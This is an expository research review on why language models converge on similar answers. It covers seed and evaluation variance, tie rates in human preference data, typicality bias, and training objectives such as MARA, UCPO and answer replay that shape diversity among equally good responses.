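Evaluation noise can account for most of the apparent variation between runs, but its share can differ greatly between models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation with unlimited test items was only 0.21, so only about 7% of the variance would remain. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so about 86% would remain.

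In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for different solutions with similar training loss. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying the learning-rate schedule rather than the seed, and searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest gap within such a pair shrank steadily as they evaluated more samples, and they found no meaningfully different solution. This is some evidence that the schedule doesn't select between distinct outcomes, at least in this setting, where all the training examples pushed the model in the same direction.

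It is harder to tell whether one run's solution is better than another's or just equally good, because that depends on what raters prefer. Training loss and standard test scores aren't enough to tell, as the BERT runs showed. Researchers would need to ask raters to compare the models' responses, including on unusual prompts where the models differ most.

To rule out all three explanations, a study would need to continue training until the differences stopped changing, retest the models on new prompts, have raters compare them, and use many seeds. If one training run in ten ends at a less common solution, three runs have a 73% chance of missing it, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per training method to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points,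 but they didn't have the resources for either.

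## Human ratings and released models

Large collections of human ratings give some idea of how often responses tie, and released models show which responses training has ended up favoring.

### How often responses tie

On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, a voter can pick a winner, call a tie or mark both answers as bad. In one public release of these votes, 29.4% of comparisons were ties, according to *TODO* (2024). Counts in *DIAL* (2026) suggest that about two thirds of such ties mean "both bad". The table shows these counts as percentages, with the same figures for two other sets of human comparisons.

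| Dataset | One answer wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 70.2% | 10.5% | 19.3% |
| MT-Bench | 70.2% | 29.8% | 0% |
| PandaLM | 89.1% | 10.9% | 0% |

A tie between two bad answers adds no equilibria if a better answer beats both. Ordinary ties are more common between models of similar quality. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, but 21.1% across pairs where neither model won much more often than the other.

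These votes record when an individual is indifferent, but not when a population is evenly split between voters who each pick a winner. Detecting such a split requires several people's ratings of the same pair, which few datasets keep. For example, *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that only one participant rates each conversation in the PRISM dataset.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained individual ratings for the datasets MultiPref (four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively, each response had a rater who strongly preferred it. The original release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so developers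 who train on it see less division than the raters expressed.

The researchers also read samples of the pairs that raters disagreed on to find out why. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in a response played a part in only 14% and 24%. This suggests a divided population with lasting differences in taste. But each rater judged a pair only once, so the repeat test from Saravanan and colleagues can't be used here to rule out wavering by individual raters.

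A few raters can disagree about a pair of responses even when the population isn't close to evenly split. If 75% of a population prefers one response, four random raters will disagree 68% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts and found that raters often disagreed. Even with 25 ratings, a 13 to 12 split is compatible with a true preference anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The ratings therefore show that indifference and division are both common, but not how many pairs lie within a percentage point or two of an even split.

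### Reward models on tied responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined how reward models score pairs of responses that most raters had called a tie. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave its favored response an average win probability of 66% on these pairs, compared with 79% on pairs where raters agreed on a winner. For Skywork, a leading public reward model, the figures were 76% and 84%.

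These averages can't fall below 50%, because they always refer to the response that the reward model scores higher. Random errors alone can therefore raise them, but training acts on random errors too. At a KL penalty weight of 0.1, a predicted win probability of 66% multiplies the odds of the higher-scored response over the other by about 760. When the researchers trained the reward model on every rater's label instead of the majority label, the average on tied pairs fell to 58%, which would still multiply the odds by about 25.

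Jiang and colleagues compared the scores of six reward models with average human ratings. The correlation was weaker among responses with nearly the same average rating, and also among responses that divided raters. Part of the first drop is unavoidable, because much of the remaining variation in those averages is noise that even a perfect reward model couldn't predict.

### A preference for familiar text

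Raters may also have a small bias that breaks apparent ties in the same direction every time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people slightly favor text that is familiar and easy to process, and that this typicality bias is a major cause of collapse. They use a pretrained model's probability for a response as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

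r(y) = quality(y) + a · log reference(y)

where a is the strength of the bias. With a KL penalty of weight b (β in earlier sections), the best policy is proportional to reference(y) · exp(r(y)/b). The bias contributes a factor of exp(a · log reference(y)/b), which is the same as reference(y)^(a/b). The best policy is therefore

policy(y) ∝ reference(y)^(1 + a/b) · exp(quality(y)/b)

If several responses have equal quality, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their reference probabilities to the power 1 + a/b.

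Suppose a model can tell three equally good jokes and the reference policy gives them odds of 4:2:1. Without the bias, penalized training would keep those odds. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 the exponent is 6, so the odds become 4096:64:1, and the most familiar joke's share rises from 57% to 98%.

The jokes in this example are equally good, but they don't tie in the preference game. The most familiar joke beats the second with 59% of the votes and the third with 67%, so the game without a penalty has only one equilibrium, which is to always tell the most familiar joke. With a much weaker bias of a = 0.05, the most familiar joke would beat the least familiar with only 51.7% of the votes, which would be hard to distinguish from a tie. Training would still double the odds between them, from 4:1 to 8:1.

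The reference policy in this formula both anchors the penalty and serves as a proxy for what raters find familiar. Choosing a different reference policy would change the anchor but not the raters' taste for familiar answers. If raters everywhere share that taste, it pushes every developer's model towards the same answers.

### Evidence for the typicality account

To estimate the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer dataset that raters had scored as equally correct. They tested whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimate of a was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

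These numbers can't go straight into the formula, because the bias was estimated from the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 200 tokens, an estimate of 0.57 per unit of average log-probability corresponds to a = 0.57/200, or about 0.003. At b = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.03 instead of 6.7, so it would barely sharpen the distribution. The bias can still matter between two responses, because a gap of one standard deviation in the data would multiply the odds by about 33. An exponent near 6 is plausible only for answers of about one token, and HelpSteer's raters judged much longer ones.

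The estimate may also include other preferences, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or detail. The regression has no term for length. Longer responses often have a higher average probability per token, because later words are easier to predict, and raters tend to prefer them.

In four more datasets, the researchers found that the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. They didn't hold correctness fixed in this comparison, and GPT-4 rather than people labeled one of the datasets.

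They also measured the diversity of poems written by Tülu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, at different stages of its training. Diversity was 100% minus the average similarity between poems written for the same prompt. It fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore came before training used any preference data, so biased preferences can't explain that part. Biased preferences could explain the further loss under DPO, but so could small accidental majorities in the labels.

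The paper's remedy is to prompt for several responses together with their probabilities. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for a single response, which shows that the trained models could still produce the alternatives, but not that typicality bias had made them rare. In a separate test, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the possible answers worked about as well. With up to 100 answers to each simple question, a small Llama model covered 92.4% of the possible answers when asked only for the answers and 93.8% when also asked for probabilities. GPT-4o covered 92.8% and 87.2%, respectively.

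### How similar released models are

Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots. They sampled 50 responses per prompt from each model and converted each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is near 1 if the texts mean almost the same thing.

In 79% of model-prompt pairs, the model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Among the 25 models described in most detail, the average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from developers in different countries, had a similarity of 0.81 and used some identical phrases when describing a phone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

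Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these numbers lacked a suitable baseline. Responses to unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In the original responses, they found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, while 61% of pairs from a single model did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Answering the same prompt therefore accounts for much of the measured similarity, but not all of it.

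Schaeffer and colleagues labeled the metaphors that models used for time and found the river in 80.5% of responses from 15 newer models and 90.2% of responses from 43 of the original ones. Time was also among the least varied of 12 topics. They had no human answers for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the models were unusually uniform or whether people also favor the river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time.

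In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared answers from 23 open-weight models with answers from human volunteers. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages, each answered by about three volunteers. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from different people, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.857 between answers from the same model. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. However, the model answers were about four times as long as the human ones, and the researchers checked the effect of length only for answers from the same model.

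Embeddings can also hide differences between models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu et al., 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures. On each measure, a score of 1 means that answers from two models differ no more than two answers from the same model do, and 0 means that they differ as much as random answers to different prompts. The models scored 0.905 on embedding similarity, but only 0.341 on a measure of shared wording and 0.115 on how they open a response. They tend to express similar content in different words.

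This distinction affects whether models appear to be converging over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) asked models to suggest unusual uses for objects and found that the average embedding distance between different developers' models fell from about 0.50 for the earliest releases to below 0.40 for the latest. In five families of open models, Qiu and colleagues found that embedding distance fell by 10% between 2024 and 2026, but rose by 9.6% when they matched responses sentence by sentence. Most of their measures showed individual models becoming more repetitive and different models becoming less similar to each other.

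### Explanations for the similarity

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that developers share, among other things, text from the same web crawls, similar architectures, the goal of predicting the next token, and overlapping fine-tuning methods. Shared pretraining data would make similar outputs the most probable ones in different base models. If "time is a river" is the most common metaphor for time in the training text, it is likely to be the most probable one in every base model. But shared data alone doesn't explain why trained models' outputs are so much more repetitive than those of their base models.

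Training models on one another's outputs could spread both ideas and exact phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the overlap between developers' models, and note that OpenAI's models tend to be unusually similar to those from other companies. This similarity could arise because other developers trained on text from OpenAI's models, or because OpenAI's models give the most conventional answers. Preference labels written by GPT-4 could also make models more alike, because every model trained on them would learn from the same rater.

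A bias shared by human raters would make models more alike during preference training. Qiu and colleagues found that the embedding distance between two training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that, within the OLMo family, stories from the SFT model were less alike than those from the DPO and reinforcement-learning models. However, the Allen Institute for AI built both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so they may share preference data and methods as well as any bias common to raters.

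Similar algorithms would make models repetitive in similar ways. But an algorithm that amplifies a leading answer, as GRPO does, would bring two models to the same answer only if that answer was already ahead in both. Similar algorithms therefore explain agreement between models only if the models also started out similar.

Researchers can't tell these explanations apart by observing released models, because the explanations mostly predict the same winner. The river metaphor is common in pretraining text, familiar to raters, frequent in other models' outputs and probably already the most likely answer when preference training begins. Different causes can even produce identical probabilities. If a base model gives three one-word answers probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, a typicality bias with a equal to b squares them, giving 16:4:1. Sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.5 gives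 the same ratio without preference training.

Developers also change many things between models and seldom publish their data. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. To separate the explanations, researchers would need experiments that vary one factor at a time, like those that crossed base models with fine-tuning datasets. They would also need to check that raters like the answers equally, since raters may prefer the river metaphor.

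### Convergence and chance

If chance mainly determined which answers a model settled on, training would make each model more repetitive without making different models more alike. Suppose two models each initially suggest soup 60% of the time and an omelette 40% of the time. Their suggestions will match 52% of the time. If random drift then makes each model settle on a single dish, with a 60% chance of soup, the two will settle on the same dish in 52% of cases, so on average they are no more alike than before. The same holds for average embedding similarity, as long as the models drift independently and no answer has an advantage.

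The fall in distance from 0.252 to 0.172 is therefore hard to attribute to independent drift. Something pushed both pipelines towards similar answers, but it need not have been tie-breaking. Preference training also removes answers that raters dislike, and two models become more alike when they stop making different mistakes. Many models also concentrate on the same metaphor, which fits that metaphor having a shared early lead better than it fits independent luck. In the earlier 20-token experiment, the token that started ahead won all ten runs from unequal starts.

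The 15 newer models in Schaeffer and colleagues' test came from three developers, so counting each model separately would overstate the evidence. If each developer's models had settled at random on one of five equally good metaphors, all three developers would have ended up with the same one 4% of the time. Agreement could also come from copying. If one influential model settled on an answer by luck and other developers trained on its outputs, their models would converge on that answer too.

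Chance could play a larger part in features on which models still differ, such as opening lines, closing lines and headings. Qiu and colleagues found that many of these habits became pronounced during SFT, and that mismatches in openings, closings and headings had increased by the end of training. These differences could also come from the example answers each developer chose. Comparing two released models from different developers can't separate the two explanations, because the models differ in both their data and their seeds.

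## Training objectives that single out one equilibrium

If developers can control which equilibrium training reaches, changing the objective should predictably move models towards a different one. Several research groups have tried this, mostly with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and gives every correct one the same reward. Correct answers therefore tie exactly, as soup and the omelette do.

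### Keeping or canceling the reference's ratios

The KL penalty singles out an equilibrium, since at any positive weight β the best policy keeps tied responses in the same ratio as the reference policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, treat this as a flaw, because lowering β never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. The title overstates the problem for exact ties, because the penalty doesn't concentrate the policy on fewer of the tied responses than the reference does. The title fits unequal rewards better, since at β = 0.001 a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the reference's odds in favor of the higher-reward response by about 10⁴³.

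*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that replacing the usual KL divergence with another member of a family called f-divergences could protect diversity. At an exact tie, however, no penalty of this kind changes the optimal ratio. An f-divergence has the form

Σ reference(y) · f(π(y)/reference(y))

where f is a convex function. At the optimum, r(y) − β · f′(π(y)/reference(y)) is the same for every response the policy uses. Two responses with equal rewards therefore have equal values of f′, and if f is strictly convex, they also have equal values of π(y)/reference(y). A different divergence could still affect how strongly training resists random drift.

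GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response and takes the good response z that the reference makes most probable as an anchor. Every good response y then earns

r(z) + β · log(reference(z)/reference(y))

In the formula for the best policy, reference(y) · exp(reward/β), the reference(y) term inside the reward cancels the one outside it, so all good responses have the same probability. With a reference of 60% soup, 20% omelette and 20% crackers, and β = 0.5, the omelette gets an extra 0.55 of reward. This changes the best policy from 71.7% soup, 23.9% omelette and 4.4% crackers to 48.5% soup, 48.5% omelette and 3.0% crackers.

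The bonus shrinks with β. At β = 0.001 it is only 0.001, which sampling noise could easily hide, and without a KL penalty it disappears. The threshold also matters, because MARA treats all responses above it as equally good, even if their rewards differ.

In one test, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded it for either number. With an ordinary KL penalty, they tried several values of β and several seeds, and all but one run collapsed onto a single number. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often.

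Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the starting model favored, but apparently some didn't. A run that settled on 2 can't have reached the optimum of the penalized objective, because that optimum makes 1 more likely than 2 at every β. The reference model's ratio therefore doesn't fully explain the collapse, and chance during training probably contributed.

The effect was smaller on open-ended questions from chatbot users. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 3.88 functionally distinct answers after standard training and 4.14 after MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. A version of MARA that reverses the KL divergence averaged 4.62. Embedding-based diversity stayed near 0.19 in all three cases, below the base model's 0.22.

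### Rewarding rare correct answers

Lochab and colleagues, who ran the 20-token experiment, propose an objective that targets equal probabilities directly. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO) maximizes

log(probability of a correct response) − τ · KL(uniform, q)

where q is the policy's distribution among correct responses and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Only one policy maximizes this objective. It gives no incorrect responses and makes all correct ones equally likely.

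In practice, UCPO redistributes the total advantage that GRPO divides equally among the correct responses in a group. It divides a fraction 1 − τ equally and the rest in inverse proportion to each response's probability. The probabilities of long solutions can differ by factors of thousands, so by this formula the least probable one usually gets nearly all of the second part. With eight correct solutions and the paper's τ of 0.2, the least probable solution gets about 30% of the total and each of the others about 10%.

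The researchers trained three models on 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of problems the models solved in one attempt and in at least one of 64 attempts.

| Model | GRPO, 1 attempt | UCPO, 1 attempt | GRPO, 64 attempts | UCPO, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
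| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

At 64 attempts, UCPO's largest gains were on AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems. The larger DeepSeek model gained 10 points (three problems) and Qwen2.5-7B gained 13.3 (four problems). Another method, which adds an entropy bonus to the advantages, matched UCPO's AIME24 score on the DeepSeek model and scored higher on Qwen. It also came within a point of UCPO's five-benchmark average on both models. The benefit therefore may not depend on a uniform target.

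Another measure was the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. This share rose from 18.2% with GRPO to 21.5% with UCPO. The solutions became more varied, but the measure can't show whether their probabilities became equal.

UCPO also can't correct an imbalance when every response in a group is correct, because GRPO's advantages are then all zero and leave nothing to redistribute.

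Inverse probability scaling, proposed by Sinha and colleagues, can still correct an imbalance in such a group if the responses include more than one outcome. It divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. If a group contains six soups and two omelettes, each with a reward of 1, the scaled rewards are 1.33 for each soup and 4 for each omelette, with a group average of 2. Each soup therefore has an advantage of −0.67 and each omelette has an advantage of 2, so the update moves the policy back towards balance. If all eight responses are soup, neither method moves the policy in either direction, so neither can restore balance once the policy has fully collapsed.

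The target share of each outcome is proportional to its reward, so outcomes with equal rewards get equal shares. The shares depend on the reward's zero point. For soup, omelette and crackers, rewards of 1, 1 and 0 give target shares of 50%, 50% and 0%, but adding 1 to each reward changes the targets to 40%, 40% and 20%. Comparisons between responses determine only differences in reward, so a developer who uses this method with preference data has to choose the zero point separately.

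Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a grid with several equally rewarded regions, where they knew the target distribution exactly. In two dimensions, the distance from the target fell from 0.028 with GRPO to 0.003 with their method. In four dimensions, it fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

They also trained language models on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid answers. They measured the share of valid answers that a trained model produced over repeated samples, averaged over five seeds.

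| Puzzle | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains among the methods here, but they depend on the settings. On causal graphs, results ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and scaling cap. The table above shows the best result.

A test on designing drug molecules is harder to interpret. On one task, Sinha and colleagues found 1,478 high-scoring molecules with their method and only one with REINVENT, a standard algorithm. On a task with the same name and threshold, GX-Chen and colleagues found 5,433 with REINVENT and 5,635 with MARA. Sinha and colleagues' limit of 5,000 evaluations alone doesn't explain REINVENT's poor result, because GX-Chen and colleagues' version needed only about 1,400 to find its first 100 molecules.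 The two baselines must have differed in some other way, so Sinha and colleagues' gain may come more from a weak baseline than from their method.

### Replaying solutions

All these methods learn only from what the current policy samples. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) instead store one example of each distinct correct solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally. This adds a loss term that is smallest when the policy splits all its probability evenly among the stored solutions, which may not include every correct solution.

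Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five types of problem. A program can check whether each answer is correct and identify which solution it represents. They measure diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem represent different solutions. Even capable models can score poorly on this measure. On 128 graph-coloring problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a valid coloring in all 1,024 attempts, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical.

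The experiments used a half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. Adding replay raised average diversity from 0.004 to 0.372 and the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts by 34 percentage points. On graph coloring, diversity reached 0.711, equivalent to about 3.5 equally common colorings out of an average of six known ones. On algebra it was only 0.018, although each problem had at least five solutions.

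Replay also gives the model extra practice on correct answers, which could explain some of the gains. Comparing equal weights with weights based on how often the model found each solution isolates the effect of equal weighting. With equal weights, the model found 0.32 more additional solutions per problem in eight attempts, with no clear difference in accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that changing the target distribution changes what a language model learns.

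They also tried six strengths of KL penalty. The table compares the strongest, β = 0.3, with replay on two types of problem.

| Problem | Method | Solved within 8 attempts | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planning | KL penalty | 82.5% | 0.931 |
| Meal planning | Replay | 79.7% | 0.557 |
| Algebra | KL penalty | 20.7% | 0.099 |
| Algebra | Replay | 81.6% | 0.039 |

The starting model's diversity on meal planning was already 0.91, so keeping its ratios worked well. On algebra, the penalty preserved slightly more diversity than replay but prevented most of the learning. On graph coloring, replay combined accuracy and diversity better than the penalty did at every penalty strength tested.

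UCPO barely changed average diversity in the same benchmark. One likely reason is that it seldom had any advantage to redistribute, because only 1.5% to 36% of the groups in ordinary Dr. GRPO runs, depending on the problem type, contained both correct and incorrect answers. UCPO also wasn't tuned for the benchmark.

### Equal shares and duplicates

These experiments show that developers have some control over which equilibrium training approaches, but they don't show which one developers should want. The maximum-entropy equilibrium is an obvious candidate because every game has exactly one and finding it doesn't require a reference policy. In 2018, David Balduzzi and colleagues recommended it for ranking game-playing agents, partly on the grounds that adding a copy of an agent should not affect the result.

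When responses tie, adding a copy of one does change the policy, as it did in the logit model. Suppose soup (A) and the omelette (B) tie, and we add A′, the soup recipe with one word changed in a way no rater cares about. Each of the three texts gets probability one third, so the policy suggests soup two thirds of the time instead of half.

If ten phrases in the soup recipe each have two equally good wordings, the recipe has 1,024 versions. An equal split among exact texts then gives an omelette recipe with only one wording a probability of about 0.1%, so this split favors the answer with more possible wordings.

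The claim about copies holds in some games. If three responses beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, the payoffs fix each one's share at one third. A copy of the first then splits that third with the original, and the other two keep theirs. The claim also holds for scores in the tied game, since every response wins half the time against the equilibrium with or without the copy. Adding the copy therefore doesn't change a ranking based on those scores, but it does change a policy that has to suggest dinner.

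MARA and UCPO are both designed to equalize probabilities among exact texts, so an outcome that more texts can express gets more total probability. Inverse probability scaling and replay avoid this by treating answers with the same outcome as one answer. In Sinha and colleagues' grid, 35 paths led to one endpoint and 7 to the other, and inverse probability scaling kept the two endpoints about equally common.

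But someone has to decide which answers count as the same. When d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated their analysis with broader definitions of a solution, most of the benefits of replay remained, though the results for Python problems depended more on the definition. In ordinary conversation, no program can determine whether two answers make the same suggestion.

Lochab and colleagues offer two arguments for equal shares. First, they prove that an equal split is best when the objective includes a small reward for entropy, which assumes that entropy is worth having. Their second argument, which is stronger, applies when some correct responses stop working after training and nobody knows in advance which. If s of m responses fail, an equal split keeps at least 1 − s/m of its probability on working ones, and no other policy guarantees as much. For example, if either soup or the omelette becomes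 unavailable, an even split still gives a usable suggestion half the time, but a 93 to 7 split might do so only 7% of the time.

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested a similar situation by removing an option, such as an ingredient or a color, after a model had given eight answers. In all five types of problem, models trained with replay were more likely to have given an answer that still worked.

This argument also favors grouping duplicates. If the shop runs out of lentils, both versions of the soup fail together. Dividing the probability equally between the two dishes, rather than among the three texts, raises the omelette's share from one third to one half.

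### Staying near the reference

The equilibrium nearest the reference handles duplicate answers better. If the reference gives soup a total of 50%, penalized training keeps that total however many wordings it is split between, and nobody has to define which answers are the same.

The reference can also contain information that the reward lacks. GX-Chen and colleagues note that developers keep the model near the reference so that text stays coherent and generated molecules stay chemically valid. *SAGE*, which adjusts the reference during training instead of removing it, warns that a model trained without one can exploit flaws in the reward. A checker may also accept a risky or expensive solution, which may be rare in the reference because people seldom recommend it.

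But a response can also be rare because few people have written about it. If the training text contains three times as many soup recipes as omelette recipes, that isn't evidence that raters want soup three times as often. If half the population prefers omelettes, keeping the reference's three-to-one ratio could give them only a quarter of the suggestions.

### Proportional shares

When a population is divided, another option is to give each response a probability equal to the share of people who like it best. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues for this using a near-tie, where a tiny shift in opinion reverses the outcome of both unpenalized reward training and Nash learning but would barely change a proportional policy.

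A proportional policy is one of the equilibria when soup and the omelette are exactly tied, but usually not otherwise. For example, if 70% of people want soup and 30% want the omelette, a policy that always chooses soup beats one that chooses soup 70% of the time and the omelette 30% of the time in 56% of comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some fixed fraction of its proportional share and always choose a response that beats all the others.

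Proportional shares can also satisfy fewer requests. If the 30% who want the omelette won't eat soup, and the others won't eat the omelette, always serving soup satisfies 70% of requests. Choosing soup at random 70% of the time and the omelette 30% of the time satisfies only 58%, because people often get the dish meant for the other group. When the population divides evenly, both policies satisfy half of requests, but only the random split spreads the failures across both groups.

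A larger obstacle is that the preference table doesn't reveal the shares. With two responses and raters who all have a definite preference, it does. With three responses it may not, as these populations show:

- Half rank soup, omelette, crackers, and half rank crackers, omelette, soup. The first-choice shares are 50% soup, 0% omelette and 50% crackers.
- Half rank omelette, soup, crackers, and half rank crackers, soup, omelette. The shares are 0%, 50% and 50%.
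- All six possible rankings are equally common. The shares are one third each.

In all three populations, every pair of responses splits 50 to 50, so the tables are identical and every policy is an equilibrium. The first-choice shares depend on which preferences belong to the same person, and averaging each pair separately discards that information.

Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on the share of people who like a response best. That share can't exceed the response's lowest win rate against any alternative, since those people always vote for it. Their rule makes each response's probability proportional to this limit. In the three populations above, all the limits are 50%, so the rule gives each response a probability of one third. In the first population, soup gets two thirds of its proportional share.

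No rule based on the table can guarantee more than that. One of the three responses must have a probability of at most one third, and in some population with the same table, half the people like that response best. With M responses, the same argument limits the guarantee to 2/M, which is very small when a prompt has thousands of possible answers.

In the original dinner example, where 70% of raters prefer either dish to crackers, the limits are 50% for soup, 50% for omelette and 30% for crackers. The rule therefore gives crackers a 23% probability, because up to 30% of people might like them best. Kim and colleagues add a setting that concentrates probability on responses with higher limits. Raising it removes crackers and leaves soup and omelette equally likely.

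Duplicates also distort this rule's result. With soup, its copy and the omelette, all three limits are 50%, so soup and its copy together again get two thirds. If the policy could instead pick a random person and give that person's favorite, soup would keep its correct share of one half.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. To measure proportionality, they divided each film's probability under the policy by the share of people who ranked it first, and took the lowest ratio. At the most proportional setting this ratio was 0.49, and the policy beat random recommendations 60% of the time. Reward training and Nash learning beat random recommendations 78% and 77% of the time, but both gave zero probability to at least one film that some people ranked first.

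The language-model results were weaker. On synthetic questions about favorite colors, the figure was 0.09 with the new rule and zero with DPO, while the win rate against the starting model was 62% with the new rule and 86% with DPO. On a set of ordinary instructions, the figure was 0.14 with the new rule and 0.13 with DPO when the researchers defined the groups by expertise. When they defined the groups by style, it was 0.50 with the new rule and 0.38 with DPO.

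Developers wouldn't need these limits if they had better data. They could ask raters to choose a favorite from several responses, or record which comparisons came from the same person, to reconstruct each person's ranking.
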